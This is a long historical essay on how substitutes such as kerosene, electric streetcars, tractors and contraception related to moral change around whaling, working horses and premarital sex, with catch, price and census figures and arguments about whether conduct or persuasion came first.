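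Cheap labour for whaling ships was becoming scarce faster than whales were. As American factories grew, wages on land rose and many of the best crewmen left the sea. Davis and colleagues found that whaling productivity fell as wages on land rose, with their index dropping from about 1.2 in the 1820s to about 0.4 at the end of the Civil War. A smaller catch then had to cover the costs of each voyage. Whale oil therefore lost ground to its rivals partly because American industrialisation made it more expensive, independently of any change in lighting.

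The Civil War did sudden damage to American whaling. Two Confederate raiders, the *Alabama* and the *Shenandoah*, attacked whaling ships, and the loss of Southern cotton idled mills that had bought sperm oil for their spindles. Average whale oil output in 1860–64 was about half that of the previous five years. Two earlier wars and a British tariff had left very little of the fleet by 1814, but owners rebuilt it into the largest in the world. After 1865 the industry recovered only slightly. Petroleum was a large difference between the two periods, though wages were also higher by then, and railways and cotton mills offered better investments.

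Congress also taxed alcohol from 1862 to help pay for the war, which made the mixture of camphene and alcohol much more expensive. Davis and colleagues do not mention this tax in their account of the market. The tax may help explain why kerosene beat camphene, but it cannot explain why whale oil lost, since a tax on a rival fuel would have helped whalers. Kerosene had also overtaken whale oil by value before the tax began.

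### Explosive harpoons and margarine

The factories later processed whales that sailing crews had mostly left alone. Blue, fin and sei whales, known as rorquals, swim too fast for a rowing boat to catch and sink when they die. *Modern Whaling* (Davis, Gallman and Gleiter, 1997) describes a blue whale that a Scottish expedition hit with three harpoons. It towed three boats and a 340-ton steamer for fourteen hours before the lines broke.

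Svend Foyn, a Norwegian captain, solved the problem in the 1860s by combining several devices. He mounted a cannon on the bow of a small steamship to fire a heavy harpoon with an explosive charge. The line ran up to the mast and down to springs in the hold, which yielded like a fishing rod when the whale pulled. A steam winch then kept the dead whale from sinking. A crew of as few as six towed the body to a shore station, where workers extracted oil from the meat and bones as well as the blubber and sold the rest as fertiliser and animal feed.

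Foyn's oil was of poor quality and the market for it was shrinking, but it was cheap to produce. A labourer in Norway earned about 30 cents a day in the 1880s, against $1.30 in the United States. Norwegian whalers killed about 18,000 whales off their northern coast between 1868 and 1904. Norway then banned whaling in its waters, mainly because fishermen wrongly believed that whales drove herring towards them. Conservationists and people who lived near the stinking shore stations also supported the ban. Norwegian companies responded by setting up stations elsewhere, from Iceland to Japan. Norway repealed the ban within twenty years, while it was seeking access to British whaling grounds in the Antarctic.

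By then whale oil had a new use in soap and margarine. Early in the twentieth century chemists learned to turn liquid oils into solid fats by adding hydrogen. This process, hydrogenation, turned whale oil into a white fat with no fishy taste, at a time when makers of both products were short of fat. From 1929 manufacturers could make good margarine from whale oil alone.

Manufacturers at first worried that customers would object to whale oil, so they generally mixed it with other oils. By the end of the 1920s this prejudice had largely disappeared. The episode resembles the gap model's case in which a new practice arrives after an invention has ended the old one. Most households in Europe and North America had stopped burning whale oil without deciding that killing whales was wrong, so they had no moral reason to refuse it when it came back as a spread. Many may not have known they were eating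 it.

*What Do We Know About Hybrid Blue and Fin Whales?* dates modern whaling in the Antarctic from 1904. In the mid-1920s engineers added a stern ramp to factory ships, so that crews could haul whales on board and process them at sea without depending on a shore station or the government that licensed it. By the late 1930s whalers were killing more than 50,000 whales a year, according to Smithsonian magazine's *We Now Have a Toll of All the Whales Killed by Hunting*.

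*Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) gives the first full count of the twentieth century's industrial catch, nearly 2.9 million whales. The table combines its totals for fin and sperm whales with a figure for blue whales from Boston magazine's *New Bedford Scientist*.

| Species | Sailing era, about 1700 to 1900 | 1900 to 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Fin whale | Very few | 874,068 |
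| Sperm whale | About 300,000 | 761,523 |
| Blue whale | Very few | About 379,000 |
| Other large whales | No comparable total | About 880,000 |

Twentieth-century whalers killed as many sperm whales in just over sixty years as sailing crews had killed in two centuries. They then killed as many again in about a decade, at a rate of around 30,000 a year, compared with an average of about 1,600 a year under sail.

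The totals include 178,811 whales that the Soviet Union killed and never reported to the International Whaling Commission. Researchers uncovered these kills with the help of Soviet biologists who had secretly kept copies of the real records. Soviet crews killed 762 North Pacific right whales and reported 11, according to NOAA Fisheries' *First Estimate of Number of Whales Killed During Industrial Whaling 1900-1999* (2015). By 2012 only about 30 right whales remained in the eastern North Pacific.

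### Did petroleum save the whales?

The sociologist Richard York thinks this history refutes the popular story that kerosene saved the whales. In *Why Petroleum Did Not Save the Whales* (2017), he argues that fossil fuels replaced whale oil in lamps but also powered the ships that chased whales and the factories that processed them. Whaling companies could then look for new uses for an oil they produced in bulk. York draws the same lesson from whaling as from his 2012 study of energy displacement. The New Republic quotes him comparing people who expected fossil fuels to suppress whaling with those who now expect renewable energy to suppress fossil fuels.

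York is right about what happened to whales, but kerosene did not cause it. Foyn's steamships depended on coal and better guns, and someone would probably have built them even if Drake had never found oil. Without kerosene, whalers would have sold oil to lamp owners as well as soap makers, and might have killed even more whales. Kerosene permanently removed one large source of demand, but it did not make whales harder to catch, so substitution alone protected them only until chemists found other valuable uses for their oil.

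Writing for the Breakthrough Institute, an American research organisation that favours technological solutions to environmental problems, Messinger and Trembath reply that substitutes saved the whales a second time after the rebound. They argue that the International Whaling Commission failed for decades, and that governments passed effective laws only after chemists, mostly at oil companies, had developed replacements for sperm oil.

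Their main evidence comes from makers of lubricants for engines and other machinery under extreme pressure, who depended on sperm oil as an additive. At an industry meeting in 1971, one specialist reported that replacements matched sperm oil in performance and price and that factories were already using most of them. Another said economical replacements "are equal to or better than" products made from sperm oil. A third was more cautious and thought relatively few would match all of its qualities.

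But the reply leaves out a law that makes the order of events look different. In 1970 the United States listed the sperm whale and seven other large whales as endangered under a 1969 act that restricted imports of listed animals and products made from them.

| Date | Replacements for sperm oil | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Gulf Oil patents cover additives made from sperm oil or from a synthetic version | |
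| 1970 | | United States lists sperm whales as endangered |
| 1971 | Lubricant makers report replacements in industrial use | |
| 1972 | A Chevron chemist writes that most components are available from other sources | Marine Mammal Protection Act |
| 1973 | | Endangered Species Act |
| 1982 | | International Whaling Commission agrees a moratorium |
| 1986 | | Moratorium takes effect |
| Late 1980s | Jojoba oil catches on commercially | |
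| Early 1990s | A synthetic wax replaces jojoba oil | |

The 1971 speeches came after the listing, when American lubricant companies already knew they would have to manage without sperm oil. They are what one would expect from an industry adapting to a ban. Some of the work on replacements must have started earlier, since factories take time to adopt a new additive, and companies may have seen the restrictions coming. But the dates do not support the claim that the United States restricted sperm oil only once replacements were available.

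Catch figures also suggest that replacements had not made sperm oil unnecessary by 1970. If they had, whalers should have been catching fewer sperm whales, but *Whaling statistics*, channel6.dk's copy of the official returns for 1969–70, lists catches totalling about 25,000 for that year. The Soviet fleet took many of these whales to meet state plans, so the total is an imperfect guide to demand, but it shows no sign that the industry was losing its market.

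A weaker version of the reply still holds. The Chevron chemist thought that replacing sperm oil depended more on economics than on any difficulty in making the chemicals, and the Gulf patents suggest that this had been true for some time. Companies could have developed a replacement sooner, but sperm oil was easy to buy, so they had little reason to until the listing. Existing chemistry then made the law cheap to obey, which probably helped it stay in force and helped other countries to follow. Lubricant makers had replacements in use within about a year, whereas master sweeps took far longer to accept the brush.

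The reply also covers only part of the catch. Messinger and Trembath include margarine among the uses of sperm oil, but Davis and colleagues explain that sperm oil is chemically a wax and that hydrogenation does not work on it. The whale oil in margarine came from baleen whales, which made up most of the century's catch, and the lubricant papers have no bearing on them. Messinger and Trembath do mention palm oil, but they date its rapid growth to the 1990s and later. Akamine's paper on Norwegian whaling dates the end of large-scale whaling for oil on the high seas to the late 1960s. Cheaper vegetable oils may have contributed to that, although depletion is a simpler explanation. Scarcity of whales had done little to end the American industry, but it was severe a century later. Rocha and colleagues describe how whalers moved on to another species each time one declined. The returns for 1969–70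 show thousands of fin and sei whales and no blue whales.

The moratorium came very late. Mic's *New Report Shows Humans Killed Nearly 3 Million Whales* quotes a calculation that whalers had made 99.1% of the century's catch by the time of the vote in 1982. Sperm whale catches fell below 500 a year in about 1983, according to Whitehead and Shin, three years before the ban took effect. National laws, tighter international limits in the late 1970s and a shortage of whales had already caused most of the decline. The moratorium could still prevent another rebound in whaling. Since it took effect, whalers have caught an average of about 12 sperm whales a year, and Our World in Data (2026) records no catches of blue or right whales.

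### A century between kerosene and whale song

In 1861 *Vanity Fair* printed a cartoon of whales holding a party to celebrate the discovery of oil in Pennsylvania. Jamie Jones, an English professor, discusses it in a book on how Americans remembered whaling. Readers evidently understood that petroleum was good for whales, but the cartoon was a joke, and nobody started a movement to protect whales because of it.

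The humane societies that Americans founded a few years later paid whales little attention, probably for practical reasons. Their members could see a carter beating a horse in the street and have him arrested, but whalers killed their prey thousands of miles away, beyond the reach of any city or state law. Many people also still thought of whales as fish. By the time these societies were well established, the American fleet was also disappearing for reasons unrelated to their work.

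Europeans long saw whales as monsters, then as a valuable resource, and only much later as symbols of conservation, according to *From sea monsters to charismatic megafauna*. Even the governments that set up the International Whaling Commission in 1946 wanted to keep enough whales alive for the industry to go on hunting them. Opponents of Norwegian whaling had wanted to protect herring and clean air. Few people in these disputes argued that killing a whale was wrong in itself.

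That argument reached a large public in the 1970s. In 1970 the biologist Roger Payne released *Songs of the Humpback Whale*, a record that became a bestseller. The following year he and Scott McVay showed in *Science* that humpbacks repeat long, structured patterns of sound. In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. In 1975 Greenpeace activists steered inflatable boats between a Soviet catcher and the sperm whales it was chasing off California, and television viewers saw a harpoon fly over the activists' heads. *National Geographic* sent a recording of whale song to more than ten million subscribers in 1979.

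Most of this happened too late to explain the American listing of 1970, which was based on the danger of extinction, but it helps to explain how a national restriction became an international one. The moratorium needed three-quarters of the votes cast, and in 1982 it passed by 25 to 7. Many of the countries that voted for it had given up whaling or had never practised it, and several had recently joined the Commission with encouragement from campaigners.

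Part of the ban's original justification also no longer applies. Scientific American reports that minke whales have largely recovered, so a purely conservationist rule might now allow a limited hunt. The governments that still refuse one have voters who object to killing whales even when the species is in no danger. Persuasion seems to have produced that view, since kerosene had replaced whale oil in lamps more than a hundred years earlier, and for most of that time people accepted whale products without much concern.

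Substitutes may still have made the campaigners' work easier. By the 1970s most Americans and Britons did not depend on whale products, so they could oppose whaling while giving up almost nothing. Norway, Iceland and Japan had access to the same lubricants and vegetable fats, but some of their people ate whale meat, which those products could not replace. All three countries later resumed commercial whaling.

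## Working horses, 1866 to 1960: humane societies, streetcars and tractors

Campaigners took up the treatment of working horses decades before machines could do most of the horses' work, whereas whales had few defenders until long after kerosene had replaced whale oil in lamps. In 1822 the British Parliament passed an act, promoted by the MP Richard Martin, that made it an offence to cruelly beat or ill-treat horses, cattle and sheep. Two years later Martin, William Wilberforce and others founded a society in London to help enforce the act. It later became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals.

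Henry Bergh, a wealthy New Yorker, took up the cause after seeing drivers beat their horses in Russia, where he was an American diplomat. According to HISTORY.com's *ASPCA is founded*, he visited the London society on his way home in June 1865. In April 1866 he founded the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA) in New York. Nine days later he secured a state law against overdriving and other cruelty, according to the ASPCA's *The Law That Launched a Movement for Animals* (2026).

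### Kinder treatment, but no end to the work

New York had outlawed some cruelty to animals in 1828, but *Enforcing Sympathy* (2019), a study of nineteenth-century court cases, finds that American judges mostly read such laws as protecting property and the public peace. In 1858 the Supreme Court of Texas threw out the indictment of a man who had beaten an animal to death, because he owned the animal. A second New York act, in 1867, covered anyone who overloaded, overdrove, beat or starved an animal, including its owner. ASPCA agents could arrest offenders without a warrant, and the society received half the fines.

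In 1874 a New York jury convicted the managers of a bus company who had made a badly injured horse pull passengers down Fourth Avenue. The judge told the jurors that hurting an animal had not been a crime in itself before 1867. By 1879, 33 states had made cruelty to animals a crime.

The humane societies' campaigns did not threaten the use of horses for work. The ASPCA's first annual report described its aim as "tenderness and humanity towards the inferior dependents of mankind". Reformers in Philadelphia built drinking fountains for horses and lobbied for smoother paving and a limit on the number of passengers per streetcar, according to The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia. The ASPCA started an ambulance service for horses in 1867. Bergh fought the overloading of streetcars for 22 years, but he apparently kept horses himself. The ASPCA's *Horses Are at the Heart of Our History* quotes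 a reporter who visited his country estate and thought his animals looked just like the bony ones that pulled New York's streetcars.

The campaign's effect on how horses were ordinarily treated is hard to measure. The ASPCA reported high conviction rates, but most of those convicted were working men who drove carts and buses. Passengers who crowded into overloaded streetcars were unlikely to be punished. *Enforcing Sympathy* concludes that the new laws came more from a wish to control disorder in the cities than from concern for animals.

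In August 1887, when the ASPCA was 21 years old, The Street Railway Journal, a trade magazine, wrote that even with the best care a streetcar horse's life was "exceedingly short". It added that people made light of the cruelty only because it was so common. About forty horses a day had died in New York City in the hottest weather that June and July.

The campaigners had still changed the law and won a large following before electric streetcars were common or anyone could buy a car. This counts against the suggestion, in the podcast introduction to Shapiro's views, that people became open to arguments for treating horses kindly only after cars had made horses unnecessary.

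### Railways needed more horses

*Cultivated meat and ‘technological solutionism’* repeats Shapiro's view that the steam engine began the move away from animal-powered transport. Trains did put long-distance coaches out of business, but they also brought far more goods into the cities. As the American Museum of Natural History's *In The City* explains, workers loaded these goods onto carts, and horses pulled the carts to warehouses, markets and homes.

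Rails within cities had a similar effect. By 1853 horse-drawn omnibuses in New York carried 120,000 passengers a day, and a typical line needed eleven horses for each vehicle. Horsecars, which ran on tracks, travelled 50% faster, and a horse could pull twice the load, according to the transport magazine Access (2007). Companies needed less horse labour for each passenger, but they lowered fares and attracted so many more passengers that they needed more horses in total. By 1890 the average New Yorker took 297 horsecar rides a year.

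The number of horses and mules on American farms did not peak until 1918, nearly ninety years after the first steam railways opened in the United States. This rebound was much like the one that followed the cotton gin.

### Why streetcar companies gave up horses

A streetcar horse was expensive mainly because it could work only a few hours a day. In 1885 one manager told colleagues that 14 miles a day was enough for a horse that worked seven days a week, according to The Street Railway Journal. Two years later an electric company offered a car that could run 90 miles a day. A two-horse car would have needed six or seven pairs of horses to cover the same distance.

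Companies therefore had to buy, feed and stable several teams for each car. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Horsecars of the St. Paul and Minneapolis Street Railway Companies* shows a Minneapolis streetcar in about 1885 with a fresh team waiting to take over. The Northern Ohio Railway Museum suggests that companies may have needed ten animals per car and says they had to replace them every few years because the work was strenuous. The trade magazine's directory for 1887 suggests a lower number, about six per car. It lists 1,400 mules for 230 cars at one Louisville company and 513 horses for 81 cars at one in Milwaukee.

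Disease could also stop the streetcars entirely, as horse flu did in many cities in 1872. In the summer of 1887 the Belt Line, a New York company with 700 horses, lost about $10,000 worth of them. Most of its horses were new to the work and had a hard route, which may explain part of the loss. The magazine's editors, who had just written about cruelty, reported that the company was seriously considering electricity.

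Once the technology worked, electric streetcars were much cheaper to run than horsecars. Scientific American's *Electric Street Cars Are More Efficient Than Horses*, reprinted from 1899, gives New York operating costs of 17.89 cents a mile for horsecars and 10.06 cents for electric cars, or 44% less. These figures exclude the cost of building power stations and laying new track, so they overstate the total saving per mile. But electric cars could also carry more people. Two horses could not pull a car with more than about 26 seats, according to *Street-railways*, while stronger motors let electric companies run cars more than twice as large.

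Hopkins and Bond, in *Scientific American Reference Book*, reprint census figures that show how quickly companies switched.

| Source of power | Miles of track, 1890 | Miles of track, 1902 |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 5,661 | 259 |
| Electricity | 1,262 | 21,920 |
| Cable | 488 | 241 |
| Steam | 711 | 170 |

In 1887 electric streetcar lines were still a novelty, and one of the leading builders advertised only eight towns where its system was running. By 1902 horses worked on about 1% of the track. New York was slower than most cities and ran its last horsecar in 1917, according to *Mass Transit and Manure* (Roka, 2024).

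The switch was quick partly because only about 500 companies still used animals in 1890, and each could convert a whole line at once. They also had to keep replacing worn-out horses, so they could reduce their herds by not buying more.

Horses continued to pull delivery wagons after electric streetcars arrived, until motor trucks replaced them. The Chicago Public Library's *Horses Go Out of Business* reports that city officials counted 77,147 horses in Chicago in 1907. One estimate puts the number of American horses not on farms at 3.45 million in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925.

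### Why farmers took until mid-century

Most American horses and mules worked on farms. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, put their peak number at 26.7 million, in 1918. By 1960 about 3 million were left.

Streetcar horses only pulled cars along a track, but farm horses did many jobs. The first petrol tractors could plough and drive a threshing machine, but they were too big to weed between rows of growing maize or cotton without crushing the plants. A farmer who bought one still had to keep horses for the rest of the work.

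Engineers removed these limits one at a time. In 1924 the Farmall became the first tractor that could work among growing row crops, and it could also power the equipment it towed. One manufacturer introduced rubber tyres in 1932, which made tractors useful for hauling. Within six years, 95% of new American tractors had them. Better air filters stopped dust from ruining engines. Olmstead and Rhode judge that most farms no longer needed horses by the early 1940s.

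Tractors also made horses cheaper, which slowed the change. Demand for horses fell as farmers bought tractors, and by 1925 a mature horse was worth less than half its 1915 price after inflation. Feed became cheaper too, because land that had fed horses could now grow crops for sale. In the gap model, the falling cost of the old practice meant that the gap closed more slowly than the improvement in tractors alone would suggest. Tractor dealers in California shipped the horses they took in part exchange to the South to keep them from competing with tractors at home.

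Farmers had turned away from horses long before the animals disappeared. Olmstead and Rhode compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one. When the price fell relative to the cost, breeders raised fewer foals. By the mid-1920s horses usually made up only 15% to 30% of the new pulling power that farmers added each year. But a farm horse could work for well over a decade, and many farmers kept the ones they had. The Depression then slowed tractor sales.

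The timing also varied by region. The table shows the percentage of farms that had tractors and the percentage that had horses or mules. Many farms had both.

| Region | Tractors, 1925 | Tractors, 1940 | Tractors, 1954 | Horses or mules, 1925 | Horses or mules, 1940 | Horses or mules, 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota to Kansas | 14% | 45% | 83% | 92% | 79% | 33% |
| Pacific states | 13% | 28% | 67% | 66% | 44% | 22% |
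| Kentucky to Mississippi | 1% | 4% | 32% | 81% | 69% | 51% |

Working animals lasted longest in the South, where tractors came last. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, gives economic reasons for the delay. Labour was cheap, and a farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco could not afford a tractor, even though it could cut the operating cost of some tasks by up to half.

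Differences in moral opinion are a less likely explanation. In 1881 the Supreme Court of Arkansas gave the state's animal cruelty law one of the broadest readings in the country, suggesting that the law protected "abstract rights" in animals. Yet in 1954, 43% of farms in Arkansas and neighbouring Louisiana, Oklahoma and Texas still had horses or mules, compared with 21% in the states around the Great Lakes. Judges' opinions are only a rough guide to what farmers thought, but no region seems to have given up horses early because people there objected to using them.

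### What happened to the horses

The number of working horses fell largely because breeders bred too few foals to replace the horses that died. By 1931 they were producing about half of the 1.3 million foals needed each year to keep numbers steady. The average age of farm horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935.

Farmers and officials worried that this would leave farms short of working animals. A December 1936 editorial, reprinted in Rural NC History's *Editorial Warns of Coming Shortage of Horses and Mules, 1936* (2013), called the figures "appalling" because only 3 in every 32 farm animals were under three years old.

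Slaughter later became more common. Csorba reports that federally inspected plants killed about 19,000 horses and mules in 1940 and more than 357,000 in 1952, mostly for dog and cat food. Csorba's yearly figures add up to about 3.4 million animals between 1940 and 1958.

Csorba also calculates that slaughter accounted for 6% of the animals "disappearing" from farms in 1940 and 49% in 1956. These percentages overstate the share of deaths that were due to slaughter, because Csorba counted disappearances as the yearly fall in the total population, which leaves out deaths offset by births. The population fell by 314,000 in 1940, but many more animals than that must have died in an ageing population of more than 14 million.

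Some farmers kept horses they hardly needed. In 1956 about two-thirds of the farms that still worked their horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days that year. Olmstead and Rhode think that affection was one reason, and that farmers' reluctance to send old animals to slaughter slowed the move to tractors. Moral concern for horses may therefore have prolonged their use on some farms.

Horse numbers later recovered because people wanted to ride. A government survey counted 5.3 million horses and other equines in January 1999, and Olmstead and Rhode note that owners kept almost all of them for recreation. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, put the total at about ten million after fifty years of growth, while EquiManagement's *Business Briefs* cites an industry estimate of 6.7 million horses from 2023. Much of the difference between these figures probably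 comes from different counting methods, but all are well above the 1960 total.

### Was the work ever thought wrong?

The growth of riding is a good test of what people concluded after machines had replaced working horses. A nineteenth-century carter could say he had no other way to move his goods, but someone who keeps a horse for pleasure has no such excuse. If most people had come to think it wrong to make horses serve human purposes, riding and racing should have been among the first uses to lose support. Instead, riding became the main reason to keep a horse. The usual moral view seems close to Bergh's, that people may use horses if they treat them well.

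There are signs of a stricter view. *Business Briefs* says horse sports may be facing more scrutiny than ever. Campaigners in New York have sought a complete ban on Central Park's horse carriages through a bill called Ryder's Law. A ban would go further than anything Bergh asked of the streetcar companies, since he only wanted lighter loads and better care. It is also much easier to demand now that the carriages carry tourists and the city does not depend on them. But the reasons Brooklyn Eagle's *Milestones* (2024) gives for the bill are that horses had collapsed and had to work in dangerous heat. Bergh would have recognised both complaints, and neither implies that pulling a carriage is wrong in itself.

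Some animal advocates object to the work itself. Rouk, retelling a story about horses and cars that is common in the animal-rights movement, says that horses do not want to be ridden and that people have to "break" them first. This view has never had the mass support that the campaigns against the slave trade and whaling had, and no country has banned horse labour in general.

Tens of millions of horses, donkeys and mules still work, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Ethiopia has more donkeys than any other country. The animals carry water, firewood, bricks and crops for people who cannot afford a truck or who live where the roads are too poor for one. As in the American South, animals have remained in use where labour is cheap and machines are expensive for the people who would buy them.

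Charities that help working animals today ask for much the same things as the early humane societies did. Brooke, a British charity that grew out of a hospital for former army horses in Cairo in 1934, provides veterinary care and teaches owners how to keep their animals healthy while they work. Its supporters live in Britain, which gave up most working horses generations ago. If that change had taught Britons that animal labour is wrong, they might now demand an end to it abroad. That they don't suggests they object to suffering much more than to work, although they may hold back because the owners would lose their living.

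### Did machines free the horses?

The claim that engines did more for horses than campaigners did is right about streetcars. Two decades of arrests and prosecutions had not stopped horses from dying in large numbers on New York's lines, but electric motors had replaced nearly all American streetcar horses by 1902. The comparison is a little unfair to Bergh, because he never tried to abolish the work. But he did want to spare streetcar horses from exhaustion and overloading, and the motors did more to achieve that than his society could.

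Few working horses retired to an easy life, so it is misleading to say that machines "freed" them. Most worked until they died or their owners sold them, and some went to the slaughterhouse. Machines prevented a great deal of suffering mainly because the generations of horses that would have replaced them were never born.

The change also did not settle whether the work itself had been wrong. Before a good substitute for horses existed, campaigners had persuaded many people that cruelty to a working horse was wrong. Companies and farmers then stopped using horses to save money, and hardly anyone had to decide whether the work would have been acceptable with better care. Some critics regard that as a lost opportunity for moral progress.

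Rouk argues that technology is morally neutral, and that the car helped bring about factory farming through trucks and the assembly line. The point about trucks is fair, but the assembly line is a poor example, because Chicago meatpackers were moving carcasses along overhead rails before Henry Ford borrowed the idea for cars. Tractors are better evidence for Rouk's argument, because they freed land that had fed horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that farm horses and mules grazed about 80 million acres of pasture around 1910. By 1960 farmers had turned most of that land over to beef and dairy cattle.

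## Does opinion follow conduct? Contraception, and experiments since 2010

The strongest historical case of opinion following conduct is Americans' views on sex before marriage, which changed after contraception made it safer. By contrast, few people decided that horse labour was wrong once motors and tractors had replaced it. Contraception made a condemned practice easier instead of replacing it, but if moral views adjust to what people do, someone who gives up meat because a cheaper product comes along might later start to object to slaughter.

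### Conduct changed before opinion

Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner (2014), in *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years*, collected American figures on contraception, conduct and opinion.

| Period | Chance of pregnancy in a sexually active year | Women who had premarital sex by 19 | Women who accepted premarital sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 72% | 6% | |
| Late 1960s | 54% | About 40% | 15% |
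| Early 1980s | 48% | 73% | 45% |
| 2002 | 28% | 75% | |

The chance of pregnancy is an average over teenagers who used contraception and those who did not. It fell partly because products improved and partly because the share of teenagers using any method rose from 40% to 80%. The contraceptive pill contributed little because few teenagers took it. In 2002 about half of teenagers used condoms the first time they had sex.

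Women counted as accepting premarital sex if they told pollsters that it was not wrong, or wrong only sometimes. In both 1968 and 1983, the share who accepted it was well below the share who had had it, but the figures for conduct are about 19-year-olds, while the polls included older women who had grown up when sex was riskier and the rules were stricter.

The polls may also exaggerate how fast opinion moved, because the series combines surveys from different organisations. Hopster and colleagues cite a stricter measure, the share of Americans who say premarital sex is "not wrong at all". It rose from about 29% in the early 1970s to 55% in the 2010s, a smaller rise than in the combined series and over a much longer period.

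### A model of shame

Fernández-Villaverde and his co-authors are economists, and they explain the change as a series of calculations. A young woman in their model has premarital sex if the pleasure she expects is greater than

*r* × (*S* − *P* + *L*)

Here *r* is her chance of becoming pregnant during her teenage years. *S* is the shame she would feel about having a child outside marriage, and *P* is how much knowing that her peers are having sex too eases that shame. *L* is what she would lose in later earnings and marriage prospects.

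They estimate that *r* fell from 45% in 1900 to 20% in 2000, assuming that a sexually active teenager has sex during only part of each year. If the shame and losses in the brackets add up to 10, the expected loss from having sex falls from 4.5 to 2. More young women then choose to have sex, even if nobody's moral views have changed.

Parents decide how much shame to instil in their daughter. They want her to avoid a pregnancy that would harm her prospects, but teaching her shame takes effort. The benefit of that effort depends on *r* squared, because shame deters her only to the extent that she expects to become pregnant, and deterring her helps only if she would otherwise have become pregnant. When *r* falls from 45% to 20%, its square falls from about 0.20 to 0.04, so this part of the benefit shrinks by four-fifths.

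But as sex becomes safer, parents also have a reason to shame more for a while, because more young women are close to choosing sex and a little extra shame changes more decisions. In the simulation, the two effects roughly cancel out until the 1980s, when parents suddenly put much less effort into shaming.

In an extended version of the model, churches and governments also encourage parents to shame premarital sex, partly to save money on unmarried mothers and their children. This motive has a historical basis. Some parishes in eighteenth-century Ireland employed a "lifter" to collect abandoned babies and leave them in a neighbouring parish. One lifter moved 27 babies in a year, and seven died in her care. Safer sex reduces the cost of supporting unmarried mothers and their children, so churches and governments in the model also stigmatise premarital sex less.

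In the basic model, the share of young women who have premarital sex rises from 26% to 64%. If parents had kept instilling as much shame as in 1900, it would still have reached 53%. By this estimate, lower risk alone accounts for 27 of the 38 percentage points, and the other 11 depend on parents instilling less shame. Adding churches and governments to the model lowers the starting figure to 17%, which is closer to the actual 6%.

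In the model, each sexually active teenager is less than half as likely to become pregnant as before, but so many more teenagers have sex that the share of all teenagers who become pregnant rises from 11.7% to 13.1%.

### What the model leaves open

The model is weaker evidence about opinion than its subject suggests. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues assume that the share of each generation that approves of premarital sex equals the share that had it, and they average over the three generations alive at the time. Approval therefore has to trail conduct, because older generations behaved differently when they were young. The model does not include people who disapprove of premarital sex, have it, and then come to approve of it.

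In the model, shame changes mainly because parents respond to risk. Conduct affects shame only through peers, and removing peer effects lowers the final rate of premarital sex from 64% to just 61%. Conduct and shame therefore move together largely because both respond to contraception.

There is better evidence that shame affects conduct. Fernández-Villaverde and his co-authors used a survey that interviewed American teenagers in the mid-1990s and again later. They combined eleven answers about shame, worry and religion into one score. Among girls who had not had sex by the first interview, those whose shame was one standard deviation weaker on this score were about 5 percentage points more likely to have sex before the second. This supports the model's explanation of why young women abstain, but not the claim that opinion follows conduct.

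The timing also fits poorly with contraception as the only explanation. The yearly chance of pregnancy fell by 44 percentage points between 1900 and 2002, but by only 6 points between the late 1960s and the early 1980s, while the share of women who had premarital sex by age 19 rose by 33 points and approval tripled. After that, the risk fell by another 20 points and conduct barely changed. Something else must have happened in the 1970s, unless a small fall in risk was enough to tip a society already close to changing.

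Legal abortion is one candidate. Fernández-Villaverde and his co-authors suggest treating the US Supreme Court's 1973 decision to legalise it as a further fall in the risk of an unwanted birth, but they leave it out of their contraception figures. Feminists had campaigned for legalisation, so including it would make the case look less like the effect of a technology.

### The pill, the law and the women's movement

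In *The Power of the Pill* (2002), the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz tried to separate the pill's effects from those of other changes at the time. The pill went on sale as a contraceptive in the United States in 1960, but young unmarried women in many states could not easily get it without a parent's consent. States relaxed these rules at different times, mostly in the late 1960s and early 1970s, so Goldin and Katz could compare young women who had early access with those who had to wait. They found that access led college-educated women to marry later and helped more of them to train as lawyers and doctors.

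Comparing states is more convincing than comparing two national trends, because the women's movement and new federal laws against sex discrimination affected the whole country. But states were also changing their abortion laws in those years. The economist Caitlin Myers re-examined the evidence in *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017) and found that legal abortion did much more than access to the pill to delay marriage and motherhood. Both studies cover marriage, careers and births, but neither measured whether women with earlier access became more tolerant of premarital sex.

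The law also began to change before most people approved of premarital sex. In 1968, when only 15% of women accepted it, the Supreme Court ruled that Louisiana could not stop children from suing over a parent's death just because their parents had never married. The judges were protecting children, not endorsing their parents' conduct, but the ruling removed one of the penalties that had supported the old morality.

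Some people had also changed their minds long before the pill existed. Hopster and his co-authors point out that Margaret Sanger founded the American Birth Control League in 1921, and that her organisation and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick helped pay for the research behind the pill in the 1950s. Historians describe an earlier sexual revolution among young people in the 1920s. Hopster and his co-authors therefore call contraception an enabling technology. It made a new sexual morality practical for millions of people, but growing individualism and women's move into paid work also encouraged the change.

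Contraception also changed the debate about homosexuality. If the purpose of sex is to have children, that counts against homosexual relationships as well as contraception. Once most heterosexual couples were having sex without wanting children, it was harder to use this argument against homosexuality alone.

*Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) argues that the pill was disruptive because people became unsure which values applied and debated them in public. It stresses that they could in principle have drifted from one sexual morality to another instead, as people adjust to living in a new city. On this account, the technology prompted moral deliberation, and persuasion helped to change sexual morality.

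Fernández-Villaverde and his co-authors also ask why rules about sex weakened so quickly when many religious rules about food did not. They suggest that sexual desire gives people an unusually strong reason to break a rule, and that contraception let them break it in private. If they are right, sexual morality may be a poor guide to how fast opinion changes when conduct changes for weaker reasons, such as a lower price.

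### Pistols, ploughs and farm animals

Technology may have weakened duelling by making it easier. Hopster and colleagues argue that the switch from swords to pistols in eighteenth-century Britain opened duels to men who had never learned to fence. Aristocrats had valued duelling partly because it set them apart. As businessmen and tradesmen took it up, it lost its prestige and began to look ridiculous. Early pistols were so inaccurate that fewer duellists died, so fear of death does not explain the decline.

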